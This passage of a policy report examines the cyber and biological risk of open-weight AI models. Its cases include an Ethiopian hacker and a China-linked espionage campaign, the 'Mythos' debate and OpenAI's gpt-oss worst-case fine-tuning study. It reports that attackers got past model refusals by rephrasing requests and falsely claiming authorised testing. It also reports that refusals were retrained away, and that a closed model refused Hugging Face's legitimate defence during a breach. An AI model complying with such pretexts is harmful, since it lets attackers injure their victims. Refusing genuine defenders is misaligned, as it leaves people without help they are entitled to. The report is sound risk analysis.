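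Two cases are documented in much more detail than the wave. The first is a hacker whose working files the research group OALABS obtained from a server he was using to launch attacks. OALABS described him in June 2026, and *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) summarises the case. The second is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

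| | The hacker OALABS studied | The espionage group |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A young man in Ethiopia, working alone | A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Claude, through the programming tool Claude Code |
| Results | Hacked at least 14 companies | Attacked about 30 organisations and got into a few |
| Human contribution | Vague requests that showed little skill | Built the attack system, chose the targets and approved the main steps |
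| Story told to the model | He had permission to test the companies' security | They worked for a security firm and were doing defensive tests |
| How it came to light | Researchers received a copy of his files | Anthropic noticed unusual use of its service |

The first man was careless as well as inexperienced. He edited his CV on the hacked server, which gave the researchers his full name and education history. OALABS thought that Claude had supplied most of the structure and technical work he lacked, from identifying possible weaknesses to collecting the data. His uplift was therefore very large, since without Claude he would presumably have had to learn hacking or give up.

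The espionage group could have done the same work with more staff. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in for only a handful of decisions. This saved the group a great deal of labour and let it attack more targets at once, but there is no sign that the group did anything a state service couldn't have done before. Claude also sometimes hindered the work by reporting login details that didn't work.

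The novice's abilities clearly grew more than the espionage group's, but the two cases don't show who did more harm. Fourteen hacked companies may have suffered less damage than one government agency that lost important secrets, or much more if the espionage group found nothing useful.

Neither attacker needed an open-weight model. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one of the novice's requests as a violation and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he rephrased the request less aggressively, repeated that he had permission, and got what he wanted. Because the closed models were so easy to persuade, an open-weight release would have added almost nothing to what he could do. Uren believes that by June 2026 the novice could have used Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a personal computer. That would have made his attacks cheaper and harder to stop, but probably wouldn't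 have made him more capable.

Open weights matter more if closed models become stricter, as happened with sexual imagery after xAI tightened Grok's restrictions. The refusals that SaferAI got from Claude Opus 4.7 suggest that closed models are becoming stricter about hacking too. Uren argues that there is a limit to how strict a developer can be, because a model cannot distinguish criminals from professional testers without information about who is asking and why.

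Open weights would mainly have given the espionage group more secrecy. Anthropic saw what the group was doing, banned its accounts and warned the victims. It could not have done any of this if the group had run a model on its own machines.

The record is also biased towards closed models, because no company can observe how someone uses a private copy of Qwen. OALABS found its hacker because he was careless, and more careful hackers are less likely to appear in reports. The two cases with closed models are good evidence that these models help attackers, but we can infer very little from them about how many other attackers use open ones.

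### Stolen access and mixed tools

Attackers can also buy access to closed models from the illegal resellers that the NCSC mentioned. Buying under somebody else's name lets them avoid the developer's identity checks and much of the risk of being banned. If such access is cheap and easy to find, the baseline should include it, and the marginal risk of open weights is smaller.

Amazon found that China-linked groups used Artex to steal login keys for AI models on a large scale. The groups used the stolen keys to run AI that searched for more keys, so the victims paid for the whole operation. Such a scheme seems to take some organisation, and a novice is more likely to buy access from a reseller or use a free model.

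A stolen API key is less dependable than a downloaded model, because the owner may notice the bill and cancel the key, and the developer can screen the requests. Resold access therefore reduces the marginal risk of open weights but does not remove it, and nobody has measured the size of the reduction.

Some attackers combine open-weight and closed models. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over several weeks from 25 September. They succeeded at about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek models and Anthropic's Claude Code, or roughly $50 per successful break-in. It is unclear which model did which part of the work. Without DeepSeek, the hacker might have spent more or met more refusals, but the campaign might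 well have happened anyway.

The hacker did almost nothing after starting the agents. This fits the conclusion of Guru and colleagues that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in orchestration, or how well they organise AI agents and tools into a working attack. By that measure, the novice from Ethiopia was a minor threat, and the espionage group, which had built its own system, was a serious one.

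Artex and similar frameworks may already have weakened this distinction. They contain much of the orchestration, so one engineer can do the difficult part once and thousands of people can download it. Civitai's users similarly relied on a few thousand people who made adapted image models. An attacker then needs both a framework and a model, and for ordinary break-ins the open-weight model may be easier to replace.

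### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

In early autumn 2026, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold Mythos crossed in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, he said, with little public evidence of much change. He concluded from this that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been more or less fine. He thought there would have been more incidents, but that they would have accelerated an existing trend rather than raised the danger to a new level.

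*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) argues against predictions made the week Anthropic announced Mythos, and lists three of them. The podcast host Robert Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Anthropic had written that the consequences "could be severe" if abilities like the model's spread. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had expected chaos, because attackers would have new flaws to exploit in nearly all software. Lambert considers this last prediction more reasonable, but says the chaos has so far been confined to companies that run large digital products.

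The argument is useful because it compares a forecast with what happened, which is rare in this debate. The comparison is imperfect, though, because GLM-5.3 may be somewhat weaker than the model whose release Lambert was imagining. GLM-5.3 was released in August, and on Epoch AI's index it matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. That puts it level with models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

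Between April and August, defenders whom Anthropic had given access to Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They had about four months to do this before GLM-5.3 came out. If Mythos had been released with open weights in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as defenders, while all of those flaws were still there. GLM-5.3 could therefore be harmless in September even if an open-weight Mythos would have been very harmful in April, and the delay would be part of the reason.

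A month is also a short time for criminals to learn about a model and build it into their methods, and for victims to notice the theft. The NCSC reported its rise in attacks only after Lambert had written both of his articles. If most of the expected harm comes from a rare and enormous attack, as the GovAI forecasts of computer worms suggest, a few quiet months were the most likely outcome whether or not the danger was real.

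On 30 October, while the Black October disclosures were still coming out, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his earlier view but was nervous about it, and noted that he is not a cybersecurity expert. He no longer thought "fine" was clearly the right word for a period in which the whole software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not collapse. He still expected companies to cope by fixing the most urgent problems first.

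He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack, which supports his original position. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, a real attacker would also have had to get people to visit a website and then profit from the theft.

Others see the events of that autumn as the harm they had expected. Dario Amodei had warned that cheap and capable open-weight models could lead to widespread and potentially devastating cyberattacks, and has said governments may need to restrict them. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models like Mythos had reached malicious actors without meaningful safeguards. Two months later, the NCSC named cheap open models as one cause of a rise in attacks.

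The attacks of autumn 2026 have been roughly as "widespread" as predicted, but so far they have not been "devastating". They are also poor evidence about GLM-5.3, because the FBI found mostly DeepSeek's Flash models on the attackers' control panels. Those models were cheaper than the best open-weight models and probably weaker at hacking. So the attacks mainly show what happens when many people combine ordinary models with a good framework. Neither Lambert nor his critics can learn much from them about what happens when attackers make full use of an open-weight model as strong as Mythos.

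### More attacks or worse ones

Nearly all the changes that agencies have reported are increases in the number of attacks. The NCSC found no new weaknesses or abilities, and its chief executive said the risk was growing because attackers could now find long-tolerated flaws at enormous scale. In the formula for expected harm, this raises the number of attempts and perhaps the number of attackers, but not the damage from each successful attack.

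More attacks can still do a great deal of harm, even if each is too small to make the news. To use invented numbers, if AI led to 10,000 additional break-ins a year and each cost the victim $100,000, the total would be $1 billion, which is what Halstead and Righetti estimate the whole WannaCry worm cost.

The strain on defenders can also make each attack worse. In late October the Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists companies call after a break-in were overstretched. Lambert reads this as a sign that the system is working. That is fair as long as the specialists can keep up, but a company that waits a week for help will lose more than one that gets it the same day.

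There are fewer signs that attacks have become more severe. The South Korean and ConnectWise cases were serious, but criminals and states had stolen data and attacked suppliers long before AI. The clearest warning comes from a test reported in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Two AI models solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built, although the testers had planted no flaw for them to find, and on 1 December the NCSC called this "a significant step up". If open-weight models trail by the usual gap, one could do the same by the middle of 2027. That would matter most for skilled groups attacking well-defended targets, because careless organisations are already easy to break into.

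The attacks reported so far better fit the view that the risk comes from many weak actors, with two reservations. State-backed hackers use the same frameworks as everyone else, and these reports are least likely to include the attacks that a capable group would most like to hide.

### Defenders with the same models

Net risk also depends on what defenders gain, and the best-known example favours open weights. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first asked a closed model to help with its defence, but the model refused because of its safeguards against hacking. Hugging Face then turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped it fight off the attack. A safeguard that blocks defenders as well as attackers can do real damage during an emergency.

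Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one such attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because attackers adapt faster. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, while a hospital cannot. The NCSC leans towards Papadatos's view. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. One likely reason is that mistakes are more harmful for defenders. An attacking agent that fails can try another target, but a defending agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes the harm it was meant to prevent.

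Current attack frameworks make so many attempts that they are easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. Detection is also of limited use to an organisation that needs days to respond to a three-hour attack.

Defenders also use open-weight models to find software flaws. Uren reports that independent researchers are getting better at this, even without the most capable models, and Cisco has released open-weight models designed for the purpose. Epoch AI's testers found a previously unknown flaw in Firefox during their experiment and told Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. But the largest published total, 10,000 flaws, came from Mythos, a closed model that Anthropic had shared with selected defenders.

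That programme partly solves the problem in the Hugging Face case. A developer can relax the safeguards for defenders it has checked, so they need not depend on open weights. The programme helps less when a small company that no developer has approved discovers an intruder at night. The company can download GLM-5.3 immediately, but so can the intruder, and the company needs someone who knows how to use it. Many of the organisations in the NCSC's account had not taken basic precautions, such as protecting their passwords and keys, and a better model would have helped them little.

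## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and the test against a skilled attacker

In August 2025 OpenAI, best known for closed models, published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The danger level it had set for biology was about helping novices, but in its main test before the release it assumed a skilled and well-funded attacker.

### What OpenAI had to rule out

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that might cause severe harm, sets two danger levels. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons beyond what the tools available in 2021 gave. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is closer to Righetti's science graduates than to the average person. A model reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a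 highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the work of making a biological weapon once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

Under its own policy, OpenAI may deploy a model it rates High only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. Examples include refusals that users cannot get round, monitoring of use, and access only for trusted people. None of these is dependable once anyone can download and alter the model, so a High rating would presumably have stopped OpenAI from releasing the gpt-oss weights.

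As an exception, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. An open-weight release could hardly meet the second condition unless the other developer's model was also open-weight.

The definition of High doesn't specify how many novices the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the policy, points out that it could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. Of Righetti's 20 million STEM graduates, 0.01% would be 2,000 people.

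### The simulated attacker

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often their models refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected that this tests only the model as released, while a determined attacker would alter it first. Their study was part of OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

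OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch. This excludes rival AI companies and the most capable states, which would gain less from gpt-oss because they already had something similar or could make it.

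The researchers then acted as the attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods on the larger model. They made one version that refused almost nothing and trained others to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. OpenAI did not publish any of these versions.

A test with a strong attacker can also indicate how much a model could help novices. If a version made by OpenAI's specialists could not meaningfully help a novice, neither could one the novice made alone. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the training data took more expertise than a novice would have, so they treat their results as a kind of upper bound on the help novices could get.

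### What the altered models could do

The biology version knew a great deal but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had gone wrong.

| Biology test | Experts' score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Better than the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (a score that four in five experts did not beat) | Better than that score |
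| Finding errors in published laboratory instructions | 42% (the median expert) | Worse |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory instructions | 36.4% (a score that four in five experts did not beat) | Worse |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. Testing only that version would not have measured the model's capability in the subject.

The weakness in the last two rows matters most for novices, who cannot find the errors themselves. An expert can make up for it and might still benefit from the model's knowledge. The result is therefore more reassuring about novices than about experts.

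Extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model scored three percentage points below OpenAI's closed o3 model, and it could not complete any of five simulated attacks on computer networks unaided. Many of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

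Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional puzzles. They thought a well-resourced group could make that many attempts in private, for example when searching public code for flaws, but that so many failures would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. They now seem to have overestimated this deterrent, because the NCSC found in 2026 that attackers' agents kept trying even though so many attempts were easy to detect.

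### The comparisons behind the release

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

For the first question, the researchers mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. In biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what someone might get by tricking the public one. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such evidence for the company's leaders, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field.

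The margin in biology was fairly small. Skilled users could bring the published model roughly level with o3, OpenAI's best closed model of spring 2025. But in July, about three months after o3 came out, OpenAI had already started to treat a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. In the later laboratory trial, the best models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to novices' performance, which suggests that the decision to publish was sound with respect to novices.

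The answer to the second question changed during the study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1, and the altered version scored three to five points higher on SecureBio's tests. Then two more open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out. On most tests, at least one open-weight model now scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to advance the field significantly. The same model would have looked like a bigger step a few weeks earlier, which is a familiar problem with baselines that include earlier releases.

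The comparison may also have made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because the researchers did not retrain the other open-weight models. A skilled attacker could presumably have improved those too. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small, but warned that developers should also consider the absolute level of danger.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but it asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For example, it added a test of troubleshooting and clarified what it assumed about attackers with few resources.

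One recommendation that OpenAI rejected was to measure how much an open-weight model could add for someone who uses closed models and turns to the open one only when the closed ones refuse. OpenAI replied that this would reveal little, because closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks that made up most of its tests. That is true of those tests, but a real attacker's requests would not be harmless, and the reviewers' proposal is close to what marginal risk is supposed to measure.

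### Would a different attacker have changed the decision?

Assuming a skilled attacker probably did not change OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. If OpenAI had assumed an unskilled attacker who could not alter the model, gpt-oss would have looked even safer, and OpenAI would have released it on weaker evidence. The model did so poorly at hacking that it would hardly have alarmed anyone, whichever attackers they had in mind.

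The assumption about the attacker's skill would matter more for a stronger model. Such a model might refuse every dangerous question as released but reach the High level once a skilled team had retrained it. It would pass a release test with an unskilled attacker but fail OpenAI's. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might eventually reach High.

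A study focused on experts might have been harder to pass. OpenAI did not directly measure how much gpt-oss would speed up a trained biologist's laboratory work. The model's failure to reach the High threshold doesn't answer that question, because experts need different help than novices do. The policy's expert threshold concerns new threats, so it doesn't cover an expert who uses the model to make a known agent faster or more reliably.

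### How skilled people could supply unskilled ones

OpenAI used a skilled attacker mainly to find the upper limit of what its model could do. Tse and colleagues give another reason to test against skilled attackers. Even if novices are the main worry, they may end up using the skilled attackers' work.

The four tiers of users differ in what they can do with a model. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on tricks and tools that others have published. Skilled developers can alter a model with public software and a single powerful computer. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, private data and computing power comparable to those of an AI developer. An open-weight release reaches all four tiers at once, while the developer of a closed model can try to keep some of these users out.

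Even if few people can alter a model, the number of weak attackers matters because ordinary users can download the altered versions that more skilled people republish. Tse and colleagues conclude that danger thresholds may need to be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones.

The argument holds only if altered copies remain capable, unskilled people can find and run them, and skilled people have a reason to share them.

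### Do altered copies stay capable?

The gpt-oss study is good evidence that skilled attackers can remove a model's refusals without making it much less capable. The altered model refused almost nothing, and its general ability on tests such as difficult science questions was largely unharmed. It improved in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing and had learned to search the web better.

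But OpenAI's specialists know their own models unusually well, and a less careful team might damage a model while altering it. OpenAI also failed to improve the hacking version, which shows that money and expertise do not guarantee new abilities. It seems easier to bring out abilities a model already has than to add new ones.

Developers can use this by removing dangerous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which models trained on filtered data withstood later tampering far better than models given safeguards after training, with no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model the missing information through a search tool.

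OpenAI's own attempt at filtering training data was milder and did not seem to achieve much. The company removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without the halving. On the positive side, Wallace and colleagues thought attackers might not gain much by putting the missing data back.

So the first premise is largely right for models like gpt-oss and would be weaker for a thoroughly filtered model. But having a copy of a capable model is not enough to make a user capable. In the computer-based trial of novices, the models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them.

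### Can unskilled people find and run them?

Finding a copy is probably the easy part. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025. Five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, so new models evidently spread fast. The history of adapted image models also shows that many people will download models that others have altered.

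But some of those ten models were about 400 times as large as others. Small models are popular partly because they are easy to run, but they are usually less capable, and some of the most downloaded may be far too weak to help with a weapon. The number of downloads is therefore a poor guide to how many people have a dangerous model.

Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors, mostly because the largest models are still difficult to run at home. This is hard to reconcile with their supply argument, since a republished copy saves the ordinary user the work of altering the model but not the cost of running it.

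Hosting companies can remove that obstacle by running the altered copy for their customers, as nudify sites do with image generators. The customers then give up some secrecy.

An attacker may also need more than the weights. Much of the altered gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from web browsing, so someone who downloaded only the model would have to connect a search tool to get the same results. Other people can package such tools too, as Artex's maker did for hackers, but each missing part will put off some casual users.

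The evidence suggests that an unskilled person can easily get a small altered model, while a large one requires money or someone else's service. Tse and colleagues give no figures on how many people use altered copies or what they do with them. The premise gets stronger over time because small models improve and computing gets cheaper.

### Why would anyone share them?

People do share models that refuse less. Wallace and colleagues cite several public "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, including one from the AI search company Perplexity. People can have harmless reasons to make one, since refusals annoy researchers, novelists and security testers as well as criminals, and popular models bring their makers attention. People who adapted image models likewise kept sharing them even though they earned almost nothing from it.

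A terrorist group that had spent $1 million deliberately training a model to help with weapons, however, would have little to gain by publishing it. Publication could attract police attention and prompt governments to tighten controls on materials. A state would want to keep its advantage, and a criminal gang might prefer to sell access. OpenAI, the only team known to have trained gpt-oss this way, kept those versions private.

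Dangerous abilities can also spread without bad intent. Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model for general science or legitimate security work might also make it better at harmful tasks. A university group that improved a model's knowledge of virology would have good reason to publish its work, since researchers are expected to share their results. Secrets can also leak, as the National Security Agency's hacking tools did before the worms of 2017.

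A seriously dangerous version of a model becomes public if just one team publishes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 teams could make such a version and each has a 2% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does is then about 64%. With five such teams it is about 10%, so the assumption that someone will publish is weaker for alterations that very few people can make.

The supply argument is therefore convincing for copies that only refuse less, which skilled people already make and share. It is weaker for copies with expert training in weapons or hacking, because fewer people can make them and most of those people have reasons to keep them secret. A developer worried about novices should test both kinds, as OpenAI did, and give more weight to the copies that only refuse less.

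### How much lower should a threshold be?

Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of giving a number. They consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A release is too dangerous when the first three together outweigh the fourth. A model that is too dangerous to release now could therefore become acceptable later, for example after companies that sell DNA start screening all their orders.

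Lowering the danger threshold for open-weight models and also testing them after alteration would count the effect of alteration twice, and might block models that are fairly harmless even after alteration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model counts as dangerous at 60 points on some test, and that an open-weight model scores 55 as released and 62 after alteration. An assessor could lower the threshold to 50 and use the first score, or keep it at 60 and use the second. Either adjustment alone would stop the release.

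Some extra caution is still reasonable after a worst-case test. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. In OpenAI's test, gpt-oss fell only slightly short of High. If a better search tool or a new training method had later raised it to High, OpenAI could have done little about the copies already downloaded.

### Which attackers the thresholds name

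OpenAI's thresholds name attackers for biology but not for hacking, whereas Google DeepMind, in Zhang's survey, described attackers in both fields.

| Policy | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Nobody named |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model working by itself | Nobody named; the model works largely by itself |
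| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |

Both companies publish open-weight models as well as closed ones, but a threshold affects a release only if the developer applies it. *Beyond the Binary* points out that in 2025 Meta released its most advanced open-weight models at the time without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety policy.

A threshold written for novices misses what the same model could do for more skilled people. The altered gpt-oss was poor at troubleshooting, which makes it much less useful to a novice who needs teaching but only slightly less useful to an expert looking up facts. A threshold written for experts has the opposite gap, because a model that could guide thousands of amateurs through making a known weapon might be very dangerous even if it taught experts nothing. OpenAI's two biology levels together cover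 much of this, but they leave out the expert who wants a known weapon.

A hacking threshold based only on how much a model helps well-resourced states could miss the novice from Ethiopia who hacked 14 companies with Claude's help, because a state service would have gained little from the same help. OpenAI avoids this problem by basing its threshold on what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. But Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers, so OpenAI's testers may have had strong actors in mind even though the threshold doesn't mention them.

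OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves out more of the damage done by weak actors than by strong ones. The threshold is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The NotPetya worm, which caused about $10 billion in damage, would fall far short, and so would any single case of fraud or image abuse. OpenAI says its other safeguards deal with lesser harms. That division makes sense for a closed model, but many of those safeguards don't apply to downloaded copies of gpt-oss.

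In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the policy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The two danger levels were still in use that November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for High and Critical biological abilities, and both GPT-6.2 models were rated High in biology and Critical in hacking, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

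The attacker's own skill matters less when a model is rated Critical for hacking. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, explains that Astra was the company's first model at that level because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI keeps Astra closed and requires stronger safeguards for it. If an open-weight model reached the same level, a single shared copy that no longer refused harmful requests could let people with little skill attack well-protected systems.
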